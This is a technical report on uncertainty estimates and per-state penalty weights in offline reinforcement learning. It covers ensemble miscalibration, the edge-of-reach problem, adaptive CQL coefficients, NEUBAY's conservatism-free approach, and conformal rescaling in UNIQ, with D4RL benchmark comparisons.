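*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, November 2026) compared uncertainty estimates with known errors for a dynamics model of a four-legged robot. The model's developers had released it with an ensemble of five predictors, whose disagreement serves as the reward penalty. Singh ran the model on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Across 100 predicted steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the total error, higher than the step count did.

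The disagreement was far too small to match the actual errors. If an estimate is calibrated and errors follow a bell curve, 68% of errors fall within one estimated standard deviation. At a hundred steps, only 4.6% did. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over a hundred steps and by 42 over 368. A larger penalty weight can correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows along the rollout.

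Errors of this size would badly distort an exponential weight. The state in the earlier example should have a weight of 403, but its weight would be only 2.5 if $u$ were too small by a factor of 6.6, and 1.2 if $u$ were too small by a factor of 31 (own calculation). The states would keep their ranking, but almost all of the extra caution would be lost.

Part of the shortfall comes from the architecture. The five predictors share one recurrent network and have 89% of their parameters in common, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared network's output. The released code also feeds the average of their predictions back to all of them at each step, which stops differences from building up. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the share of errors within one standard deviation from 4.6% to 33%. In models that Singh trained from scratch, the share was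 42% for predictors with a shared part and 48% for fully separate networks, which is still well short of 68%.

Each predictor also outputs its own estimate of the noise, $\sigma$, which the released method discards. Here Singh documented a collapse like the one derived earlier for T-CQL. The code trains on the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution, and the expected value of that loss is

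$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted mean and $y$ the true outcome. The loss is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the data are. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the trained $\sigma$ was 22 times too small and did not follow the changes in the noise. With a proper likelihood loss, which also punishes estimates that are too low, the average ratio to the true noise was 0.98. An uncertainty output can therefore collapse in an actual training run when nothing in the loss holds it up.

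The study covers one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so it is unknown how much the miscalibration would worsen a policy's performance. There is also no record of which data the released model was trained on. If the data included the ten episodes, the model's errors on new episodes could be even larger. A later section discusses the obvious remedy, rescaling the estimates on held-out data.

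### When the model is perfect and the values are wrong

Even a perfectly calibrated uncertainty estimate fails if it measures the wrong error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator, so the model error and every penalty based on it were exactly zero. According to the usual account of these methods, performance should have improved.

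Instead it collapsed on two of the three robots. The table gives D4RL scores, averaged for this report over the medium, mixed and medium-expert datasets. MOBILE was the strongest existing method, and RAVL is the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

| | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
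| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With every penalty at zero, all methods of this type become the same algorithm, so the result for MOBILE applies to all of them.

The problem comes from short rollouts. Suppose the dataset covers positions 0 to 10, the robot moves at most one position per step, and each rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts five steps (own example). Position 15 can then appear only at the end of a rollout. The Bellman update for position 14 uses the predicted value of position 15, but no update starts from 15 to correct that prediction. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. The critic's predictions for them can take any value, and the policy learns to head for the states whose values are overestimated. The untried action "jump" causes the same problem, except that here the critic is untrained on a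 state rather than an action.

To confirm the cause, they built a two-dimensional world in which the next position is the current one plus the action. With 10-step rollouts in 30-step episodes, the predicted values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. They then replaced only the values at edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states over training, with the correct ones. This solved the problem completely.

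Inflated rewards also don't explain the critic's values on walker2d in D4RL. The model would have had to predict rewards of around $10^8$ to produce those values, but the rewards stayed below 10.

RAVL replaces the penalty on model uncertainty with the minimum over an ensemble of critics, and adds EDAC's diversity term. In the two-dimensional world, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. Existing penalties correlate with this disagreement because both tend to rise with distance from the data. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident. They add that the dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that model error and critic error may both matter elsewhere.

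A method that sets $\alpha(s)$ should therefore base its uncertainty estimate on something that reflects errors in the Q-values. Uncertainty about the next state is a substitute that becomes less suitable as models improve.

### A one-dimensional comparison of four detectors

Some methods score how unfamiliar an action is instead of measuring disagreement. In May 2026, *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) compared such scores with ensembles and dropout on a task small enough to map completely. An agent at a position between −10 and 10 takes steps of up to 1 in either direction, and its reward is higher the closer it is to 0. The two datasets each contain 500,000 transitions from the optimal policy with added noise of up to 0.05 in one and up to 0.5 in the other.

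Wang and colleagues tested four ways to detect unfamiliar actions. The first measured how much an ensemble of five dynamics models disagreed, and the second measured how much a critic's output varied over 20 passes with dropout. The third used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the action is unfamiliar. The fourth used a diffusion model, which adds random noise to an action and tries to recover the original. They report that the diffusion model separated familiar from unfamiliar actions across the whole map. The autoencoder was second best. The ensemble and dropout both did poorly, and the ensemble often treated unfamiliar actions as familiar.

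They say the ensemble fails because it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But as they describe the task, the next position seems to follow directly from the current position and the step, so there is hardly any randomness to mix in. A simpler explanation is that five networks can all learn to add two numbers, and then agree about unfamiliar steps because their predictions are correct (own interpretation). The test scores familiarity, so it counts that agreement as a mistake, even though the true Q-values of this task are known. Lu and colleagues had also observed in 2021 that good penalties followed the model's error more closely than distance from the data, and could be low far from the dataset.

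The diffusion score is less reliable at detecting unusual actions that are close to the data. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the actions in 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL and used a threshold that falsely flagged 0.9% of unmodified pairs. The score detected every noisy action at noise scale 5, 97% at scale 1, and 58% at scale 0.5. The slightly unusual actions it misses most often are ones a policy is likely to try.

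In a further check on an artificial distribution with a known density, the diffusion score had a correlation of 0.97 with the negative logarithm of that density. The score is therefore a very good measure of unfamiliarity, but there is no similar result for the critic's error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for unfamiliar inputs, warns that a powerful autoencoder can reconstruct such inputs well, and that its reconstruction error should not be read as a calibrated probability. It also treats ensemble disagreement as only a proxy.

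### Agreement far from the data

Papers on offline learning often assume that separately trained networks make different predictions where they have no data. *UNIQ*, for example, calls ensemble disagreement a reliable proxy in unseen regions. Several results since 2024 give reason to doubt that reliability.

The linear case explains why the ranking can be right while the scale is arbitrary. Training changes a linear model only in directions that the data cover. In all other directions, the model keeps its random starting weights, so the ensemble's disagreement there comes from those weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that if the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ (not the penalty weight) and the plausible true weights have standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. If $\alpha$ is ten times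 too small, the variance is a hundred times too small, and more data would not reveal the error.

The same paper proves that when the training objective fully determines the predictions, disagreement in an ensemble of any size tends to zero as training continues. The true epistemic uncertainty does not change. Practical ensembles lie between these two cases, since developers tune the starting scale and stop training early. How much the members disagree depends partly on when training stopped.

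Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) points out that the members of an ensemble will hardly differ if each is itself an average of many models. If each averages 100 independent models, their disagreement is a tenth of what it would be between single models (own calculation). The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees. Forests with more trees disagreed less with each other. The paper suggests that a large neural network may also behave internally like an average of many models.

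*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar collapse in standard networks for graph data. Ensemble members that started from different random weights converged to very similar predictions. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, ensembling improved the fit to the data by less than 3%. These results come from supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, critics train on targets that depend partly on their own predictions, which could preserve more disagreement among them, or less if they share targets.

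*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, December 1, 2026) directly measured how well disagreement among networks tracks their prediction error in a simulated robot task. Three networks predicted how a scene would change as an arm pushed a T-shaped block. They used features from a fixed vision network, and a separate readout converted their predictions into block positions that could be checked against the simulator. One step ahead on familiar data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the position error. By step 15 of an imagined rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. With unfamiliar action sequences, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, but the disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

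Further tests changed the environment. On a slippery floor, the position error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times. A change in lighting that didn't affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change in the physics did. An offline method's guarantees assume that the environment stays the same, so a penalty weight can't be expected to account for a new floor. The reason disagreement failed to rise is relevant beyond this case, though. The networks received three successive images but barely used how the block had moved between them. Removing that motion from the input changed their one-step error by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor, where motion was the information they lacked.

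All three networks ignored the same evidence, so nothing caused their predictions to disagree, and Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more diverse ensemble to help. The gap between the predicted and the observed next image did rise on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its usual size. But it can be measured only after the robot has acted, so it can be used to warn an operator but not to set a weight during offline training.

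## Benchmark comparisons of per-state and fixed penalties

Researchers mostly judge these methods by their D4RL scores, because even a badly scaled uncertainty estimate might improve a policy. Varying the penalty by state raises those scores, but the best-documented gain comes from a method that doesn't estimate uncertainty, and most of the methods that do estimate it also include other changes that improve results.

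### A coefficient that follows the policy

Luo and colleagues call their method selective state-adaptive regularisation. A small network outputs a coefficient $\alpha_\phi(s)$, which replaces CQL's single weight. The network trains on the loss

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(\log\pi(a|s) - C_n(s)\big)\,\alpha_\phi(s)\Big],$$

where $C_n(s)$ is the log-probability that the policy gives to an action $n$ standard deviations from its mean. The loss lowers the coefficient in states where the recorded action is more probable than this threshold and raises it where the action is less probable.

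For a Gaussian policy with one action dimension, the inner bracket equals $(n^2 - z^2)/2$, where $z$ is the distance from the policy's mean to the recorded action, in standard deviations (own derivation). A recorded action two standard deviations from the mean therefore raises the coefficient when $n = 1$ and lowers it when $n = 3$. Luo and colleagues start at $n = 1$ and increase it during training, up to 3 on most locomotion datasets and 5 in AntMaze. They stop increasing $n$ early once the recorded actions are, on average, within $n$ standard deviations of the mean.

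The coefficient therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, and only indirectly on how much data there is. If a state has a single record, the policy can learn to reproduce that action, which lowers the coefficient even though one record is little evidence about any other action. The coefficient stays high in a state with thousands of records of very different actions, because many of those actions are far from the policy's mean (own derivation). A network usually fits rare states less well, which raises the coefficient there, so in practice it may still be higher where data is scarce.

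A sigmoid keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1.5 times the standard weight, while the exponential weight in the earlier example reached 403 times its base value. If the gains below come from the coefficient, they probably come mostly from relaxing the penalty in some states, since the method can strengthen it by at most 50% (own inference).

Luo and colleagues added the method to CQL and to TD3-BC, where it sets the strength of the imitation term. TD3-BC's policy has no standard deviation, so they used the size of the exploration noise in the algorithm's online version instead. The table gives D4RL scores summed over the datasets, with 95% intervals from four seeds.

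| | Fixed coefficient | Per-state coefficient and data selection |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, 12 locomotion datasets | 1030.4 (990–1070) | 1139.1 (1111–1167) |
| CQL, 6 AntMaze datasets | 294.1 (231–357) | 406.8 (335–479) |
| TD3-BC, 12 locomotion datasets | 1000.8 (918–1084) | 1116.7 (1096–1137) |
| TD3-BC, 6 AntMaze datasets | 131.8 (78–186) | 276.0 (247–306) |

The gains vary across datasets. For CQL they average 14.5 points per dataset on medium data, 10.9 on medium-replay, 8.0 on medium-expert and 3.9 on expert data (own calculation). The gain is larger on medium than on medium-replay, although medium-replay is the uneven kind of data that a per-state weight is meant for. In AntMaze, nearly half of CQL's improvement comes from one small maze, where the score rose from 27.8 to 80.2. For TD3-BC, two hopper datasets account for two thirds of the improvement on locomotion.

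### Choosing which actions to imitate

The word "selective" in the method's name refers to a second change. On the medium and expert datasets, Luo and colleagues apply the penalty only to trajectories whose return exceeds a threshold set separately for each dataset. On replay data, they first train IQL and keep the actions whose Q-value is above the state's value. In AntMaze, they keep only the trajectories that reached the goal.

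The penalty favours the recorded action even when that action was bad, and no weight can fix this. This selection addresses that weakness, so it could raise scores with a fixed coefficient too.

Luo and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With the selection, per-state coefficients did better than one global coefficient, which kept the policy too close to the selected data to improve on it. Without the selection, per-state coefficients performed poorly on low-quality datasets because they also pulled the policy towards poor actions. On replay data, selecting only high-return trajectories left much of the state space without a penalty, and performance dropped and became unstable. The IQL rule reduced this problem because it selects actions state by state.

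Both changes seem to help, but the ablations are plotted without a table of scores, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the 109 points CQL gained on locomotion. A comparison with FamO2O, an earlier method, gives a rough idea. FamO2O also sets a coefficient for each state, but it trains the coefficient to maximise Q-values and uses the whole dataset. When Luo and colleagues ran its CQL version on the same locomotion tasks, it scored 1064.1, a gain over plain CQL less than a third as large as that of their own method. FamO2O's lack of data selection may explain much of the difference, although its rule for setting the coefficient also differs.

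Two further changes make it harder to isolate the effect of the per-state penalty in the comparison with plain CQL. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to the critics to prevent severe overestimation. In AntMaze they also added an imitation term to CQL's policy update. The baselines came from a public code library with its standard settings.

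### Methods that use critic disagreement

*Bootstrap Ensemble Uncertainty for State-Adaptive Regularization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests uncertainty as the input more directly, because the coefficient network in its method, CURE, receives the critics' disagreement. The abstract reports higher D4RL scores than the baselines for both value penalties and policy constraints, especially on data of mixed quality. But a flexible network could learn useful coefficients from other inputs, as Luo and colleagues' does. Attributing the improvement to the disagreement would require comparing CURE with the same network given only the state. *UNIQ* instead sets IQL's expectile in each state from a calibrated estimate.

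Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn two penalty weights during training instead of fixing them. Their method, DURL, builds on the approach of Bai and colleagues, which subtracts critic disagreement $u(s,a)$ from the targets. The target for a recorded transition is $r + \gamma[\bar Q - \beta u]$, with $\bar Q$ and $u$ evaluated at the policy's next action, and the target for an untried action is $Q - \omega u$. The disagreement varies between states and actions, but the learned weights $\beta$ and $\omega$ are single numbers that apply to all of them.

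The loss for the multiplier $\omega$ is $\omega$ times the average absolute gap between the target and the prediction. For untried actions that gap is $\omega u$, so the loss is $\omega^2\,\mathbb E[u]$ (own derivation). Gradient descent on this loss can only shrink a positive $\omega$, so the multiplier behaves like a schedule that starts strict and relaxes over time. As in T-CQL, nothing in the loss makes the penalty stronger when the critics are wrong. Results also depend on the starting value of $\omega$. On walker2d's medium data, Wang and colleagues got their best result with a starting value of 5 and their worst with 3.

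DURL also has a filter for untried actions. A generative model estimates how probable each sampled action is under the data. DURL then discards the most probable actions and penalises only the rest, to avoid lowering the values of familiar actions. Wang and colleagues added this filter to three other methods, so readers can see its effect without DURL's learned multipliers. The scores are averages over 15 locomotion datasets and four seeds. PBRL is Bai and colleagues' method. MCQ is related to CQL but milder, and gives untried actions conservative target values.

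| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| PBRL | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| MCQ | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| DURL | not in the table | 84.5 |

CQL with the filter scores slightly higher than PBRL, which uses critic disagreement instead. MCQ with the filter comes within 1.5 points of DURL. A better choice of which actions to penalise therefore accounts for much of DURL's lead over CQL. If the two implementations otherwise match, the 5.3-point gap between PBRL with the filter and DURL gives a rough upper estimate of the learned multipliers' contribution (own calculation). In the component ablation, the multipliers helped more than the filter on walker2d's medium data.

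Wang and colleagues also trained SAC online in the hopper environment, treated its Q-values on 100 samples as the truth, and found that DURL's values were closer to them than PBRL's or MCQ's. This is weak evidence of DURL's accuracy, because SAC's values estimate the returns of SAC's own policy, and an accurate critic for a different policy would give different values.

### Two forerunners

UWAC, the method of Wu and colleagues, has a cleaner ablation than the more recent methods. It adds the dropout-based weighting described earlier to BEAR, which keeps the policy's actions within the range of the recorded ones. On human demonstrations with the Adroit hand, UWAC raised BEAR's score from −1.0 to 65.0 for twirling a pen and from −0.3 to 10.7 for opening a door.

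On Adroit, UWAC also limits how steeply the critic's output can change. When Wu and colleagues kept this limit and the dropout but removed the weighting, the method performed worse than both UWAC and plain BEAR, so the gain seems to come from the weighting. Replacing dropout with an ensemble gave similar scores, and dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance made no significant difference. The exact shape of the weight seems to have mattered little, perhaps because UWAC caps it at 1.5.

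*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares two uses of the same estimate, with the same base algorithm. One version subtracts the uncertainty from the value. The other, deep-SPIBB, limits how far the policy may move away from the behaviour policy:

$$\sum_a u(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s) - \hat\pi_\beta(a|s)\big| \le \epsilon, \qquad u(s,a) = \frac{u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}}.$$

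Suppose the behaviour policy takes each of two actions half the time and $\epsilon = 0.2$. In a state with $u(s) = 0.1$, the new policy can switch entirely to the better action. In a state with $u(s) = 1$, it can raise that action's probability only from 50% to 57% (own calculation).

The two versions differ most when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. If the estimate is accidentally low for a dangerous action, no multiple of the subtracted penalty is safe. A huge multiple makes the policy favour the actions with the lowest estimates, including the dangerous one, and a tiny multiple makes it follow the critic. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ in deep-SPIBB recovers the behaviour policy however bad the estimate is. CQL has a similar fallback, because a very large weight makes its policy take the most common recorded action. With a per-state weight on CQL's penalty, raising the base weight $\alpha_0$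 preserves this fallback (own inference), so errors in $u(s)$ do less damage there than in a subtracted penalty.

The experiments fit this argument. On ten datasets from two simple tasks, with ten seeds each, the version of deep-SPIBB with separate limits for training and deployment beat subtraction every time. It also clearly beat CQL on Cartpole, where the state is a few numbers and uncertainty is easy to estimate, but only matched CQL on Catch, where the state is a small image. On Atari games, with 1% of the usual data, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as plain imitation and about the same as CQL, while subtraction always scored below imitation.

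An ablation on the Atari game Seaquest raises doubts about the state-level estimate. Replacing $u(s)$ with a constant, which leaves only the behaviour policy's probabilities, still outperformed a network trained to estimate uncertainty for states and actions together. The paper concludes that state uncertainty either mattered little in this game or was estimated too poorly to help much. The uncertainty estimate therefore improved on CQL where estimation was easy but made little difference where the inputs were complex.

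### The case for dropping the penalty

All the methods above assume that an offline policy should be cautious about unfamiliar actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They argue that a penalty prevents the policy from learning that an unfamiliar action is good, which does the most harm when the recorded actions are poor.

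Ni and colleagues give the example of a bandit problem with two arms and 100 pulls per episode. The dataset has 1,000 pulls of arm A, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and none of arm B. The reward models in an ensemble disagree about ten times as much on B as on A. With a large enough penalty, the policy always pulls A, whatever B's true reward is. Ni and colleagues instead train a history-dependent policy, which remembers the results of earlier pulls, to maximise its average return over the models in the ensemble. B's reward is high in some of these models and low in others, so the policy learns to try B first and then stay with the better arm.

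Suppose the policy tries B ten times and then chooses correctly. It averages 0.45 per pull if B gives a reward 1% of the time and 0.99 if B gives a reward 99% of the time, while the cautious policy averages 0.5 in both cases (own calculation). No rule based on the state alone can adapt this way, because the state is the same before and after the trial. Ni and colleagues also prove that, on skewed data of this kind, the policy with the best average performance over the possible environments can beat the policy with the best worst-case performance by a definite margin.

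Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends the idea to robots. It trains 128 models of the environment, keeps the 100 that best predict held-out data, and picks one of these at random for each simulated rollout. The policy has to infer which kind of environment it is in from what happens. NEUBAY ends a rollout once disagreement among the models exceeds the highest value found in the dataset, but it never lowers a reward because of disagreement.

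This cut-off often allows rollouts of hundreds of steps, which also helps reduce overestimation. In a target computed over $H$ steps, the critic's prediction is weighted by $\gamma^H$, and simulated rewards make up the rest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 95% after 5 steps and 0.7% after 500 (own calculation). When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 99th percentile of the dataset's disagreement, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 45.1, and to 22.5 at the 90th percentile. The shorter rollouts brought back severe overestimation, much like the edge-of-reach problem.

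A cut-off of this kind only needs the models' disagreement to rank prediction errors correctly. If every disagreement were halved, the threshold would halve too, and the rollouts would end in the same places (own inference). This suits ensembles, which often rank errors well but get their scale wrong. The cut-off still fails if the models agree on a wrong prediction.

The effect of memory on NEUBAY's performance varied by benchmark. Removing it lowered the average score on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 75.8. On NeoRL, which has the same robots but narrower data, removing it raised the score slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8. On the four AntMaze datasets in the ablation, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory.

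Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to policies that keep learning after deployment. If offline training has reduced an action's probability to almost zero, the policy may hardly ever try it in later training and so never learn its value. They limit the claim to policies that can adapt after deployment and accept that such policies can still avoid risks.

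### Putting the penalty back

NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Its overall averages were lower than those of the best conservative methods, at 80.1 versus 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, 64.7 versus 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 versus 28.1 on Adroit and 28.8 versus 64.9 on AntMaze. The Adroit and AntMaze comparisons include only model-based methods.

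The results across datasets partly support the bandit argument. Ni and colleagues count NEUBAY among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On pen-cloned data, which combine human demonstrations with data from a policy that imitates them, NEUBAY raised the best known score from 74.1 to 91.3. On hopper's medium data, it scored 54.2, less than half of the best method's 110.8.

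To test conservatism directly, Ni and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the simulated rewards and left the rest of NEUBAY unchanged. The penalty was $\lambda$ times the disagreement, divided by the dataset's average disagreement. The table shows the average scores, excluding tasks with zero scores from the last two rows.

| | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
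| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No penalty setting clearly improves an average score, and large penalties hurt performance almost everywhere. This is strong evidence against adding an uncertainty penalty by default, because the penalty already varies with the state and its scale is comparable across datasets. The comparison is also controlled, unlike most in this field.

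Some datasets, however, improved far more than the average. The best penalty raised the score on hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, and on its random data from 24.5 to 48.2, a new best. Using the penalty on only those two datasets would have raised the D4RL locomotion average to 86.4, above the best conservative method (own calculation). But each dataset needed a different $\lambda$, and Ni and colleagues found the right one by running the policies in the environment. They had also tuned NEUBAY's other settings without a penalty, which gives $\lambda = 0$ an advantage.

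These results support a penalty whose strength fits the dataset. They don't establish that an uncertainty estimate can set that strength, since $\lambda$ multiplied the same kind of disagreement on every dataset and still had to change from one to another. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty for safety-critical uses.

### Where each method scores best

The next table compares scores from different papers, so small differences mean little. Each locomotion figure is an average over three robots, calculated for this report. The two CQL columns come from Luo and colleagues, and the EDAC column comes from Ni and colleagues' table. EDAC, the ensemble method that diversifies its critics' gradients, applies the same penalty rule in every state, but the size of the penalty varies with how much the critics disagree. A dash means the paper gives no score.

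| | CQL, fixed | CQL, per-state | EDAC | DURL | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 23.4 | 21.4 | 31.9 |
| Medium | 64.8 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 79.7 |
| Medium-replay | 72.4 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 94.0 |
| Medium-expert | 100.0 | 108.0 | 110.6 | 112.5 | 115.0 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 49.0 | 67.8 | – | – | 28.8 |

NEUBAY leads on random data, which contain little worth imitating, and on medium-replay data, which have broad coverage. EDAC and DURL lead on medium data, which come from a single policy. In AntMaze, the per-state version of CQL scores far higher than NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's weakness there to the narrow routes in the data, the robot's frequent, hard-to-model contact with its surroundings, and rewards that arrive only at the goal.

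The per-state coefficient clearly improves CQL, but on locomotion it does no better overall than EDAC (2021). Changing the base algorithm can therefore matter as much as changing the penalty weight.

### Seeds, tuning and baselines

Luo et al. and Wang et al. used four seeds, Wu et al. used five, and Ni et al. used six. On hopper's medium data, the per-state version of CQL had a standard deviation of 9.7 across seeds. With four seeds, that gives a 95% interval of about ±15 points (own calculation). The gain was 23.5 points, so it is probably real. On the large maze with varied starting positions, the score rose from 21.2 to 35.8, but the standard deviations were 12.1 and 18.9, so chance could easily explain the difference.

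Tuning adds a bias that more seeds don't remove. Ni and colleagues state that they tuned two hyperparameters per dataset by the policy's score in the real environment and reported the best result, as did the papers they compare against. If eight configurations are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 5, the best-scoring one will look about 7 points better than it is, on average (own calculation). A method with more configurations to search gains more from this. The practice also hides the main practical advantage a per-state weight could have, which is working on a new dataset without a search for the right coefficient. Luo and colleagues' method doesn't fully demonstrate that advantage either, because they set its return thresholds by hand for individual datasets.

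Some tasks leave little room for improvement. On hopper's medium-expert data, 11 of the 16 methods in Ni and colleagues' table score between 105 and 115. On the three expert datasets, CQL with a fixed weight already averages 105. Scores on these tasks can reveal a method that fails, but they hardly separate the good ones. The expert and medium-expert datasets together make up half of Luo and colleagues' locomotion total.

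Baseline scores also vary between papers. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets, CQL averages 63.9 in Wu and colleagues' paper, 74.5 in Wang and colleagues', 77.5 in Ni and colleagues' and 79.1 in Luo and colleagues' (own calculation). This 15-point range is larger than the 11 points that the per-state coefficient added to CQL on the same datasets. UWAC's scores on halfcheetah's medium-expert data differ even more. Wu and colleagues reported 127.4, which is higher than the score of any of the 16 methods in the 2026 table, but Wang and colleagues got 42.7 when they ran the official code. The two papers may have used different versions of the dataset, but a method's rank can clearly depend on who ran it.

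A cleaner experiment would keep the base algorithm, the data selection and the average penalty fixed, and change only how the weights are assigned to states. The comparison of MSG with its shared-target version came close to this. For per-state weights, the most informative control would be to shuffle them between states, which keeps their sizes but breaks their connection to uncertainty (own proposal). If the scores stayed the same, the uncertainty estimate would not be contributing to them. None of the ablations described here includes that control.

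## Calibrating the weight on held-out data

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well and still be far too small, as Singh found for a robot's dynamics model. The obvious remedy is to rescale the estimate using errors on data kept out of training. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns these held-out errors into guaranteed error bounds. *UNIQ*, by Aditya Upadhyay, uses it to set how cautious an offline method is in each state. The rescaling puts disagreement on a common scale across tasks. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting level of caution, and the published ablations don't establish that the rescaling improves the policy.

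### Nine held-out errors

Split conformal prediction sets part of the data aside, trains a model on the rest and measures the model's errors on the part it has not seen. Suppose a critic predicts the returns of nine held-out episodes and misses by these amounts, sorted by size (invented numbers):

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 3.5

For 80% coverage, the method takes the error at position $\lceil 0.8 \times (9+1) \rceil = 8$, which is 2.0. If the critic predicts 7 for a tenth episode, the interval runs from 5 to 9.

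The argument needs only ranks. If the tenth episode comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It falls in one of the first eight with probability 8/10, and then it is no larger than 2.0. In general, with an allowed miss rate $\delta$ and a threshold $\hat q$ chosen this way,

$$P(\text{new error} \le \hat q) \ge 1-\delta.$$

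In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove this for any model and any sample size, though a bad model gets wide intervals.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten episodes is equally probable. Episodes drawn independently from one source satisfy this assumption. If the tenth episode comes from a different policy, its error may be more likely to rank among the largest, and the proof no longer guarantees the 80%.

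The same procedure can correct the scale of an uncertainty estimate if it uses the ratio of each absolute held-out error to the estimate for that input. If errors are normally distributed and the estimate is five times too small, the 90% quantile of these ratios is about 8.2 instead of 1.6 (own calculation). Multiplying each estimate by 8.2 then gives intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time on average. UNIQ does not use its held-out errors this way.

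### From disagreement to an expectile

UNIQ builds on IQL, so it adjusts the expectile $\tau$ instead of a penalty weight. A lower expectile is more cautious. The calculation has four steps:

1. UNIQ randomly holds out 20% of the transitions. On the rest it trains nine value heads, three at each of the expectiles 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The standard deviation of the three heads at 0.7 is the disagreement $\sigma(s)$.
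2. On every held-out transition it computes the Bellman residual $|r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)|$, where $\bar V$ is the mean of those three heads. The 90% conformal quantile of the residuals is $\hat q$, which UNIQ recomputes every 5,000 training steps.
3. The uncertainty estimate is $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$.
4. A sigmoid turns the estimate into an expectile:

$$\tau(s) = \tau_{\min} + (\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}.$$

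With the usual limits of 0.5 and 0.9, the expectile changes as follows (own calculation).

| $u(s)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau(s)$ | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Because the sigmoid levels off, a large error in $u$ cannot produce the extreme values that an exponential weight can.

UNIQ has a second source of caution. The critic's targets use $\bar V(s') - \kappa\,\sigma(s')$, where $\kappa$ is a pessimism setting that Upadhyay chose separately for each task. The disagreement in this term is not divided by $\hat q$.

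The paper gives two incompatible accounts of where $\tau(s)$ is used. In the main text, the nine heads keep their fixed expectiles, and $\tau(s)$ trains an additional value network that only the policy update uses. That update imitates recorded actions with weight $e^{3(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. Lowering $V(s)$ by 1 multiplies the weight of every action in the state by about 20 but leaves their relative weights unchanged. The update would therefore give more weight to uncertain states without making the policy more cautious within them (own derivation).

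In the appendix, $\tau(s)$ multiplies the expectile of each head, which does lower the values in uncertain states. Heads with a nominal expectile of 0.7 then train at expectiles between 0.35 and 0.63, so they are always more cautious than they would be at a fixed 0.7. In the earlier example of two actions worth 2 and 6, the value would lie between 3.4 and 4.5, compared with 4.8 at a fixed 0.7 (own calculation).

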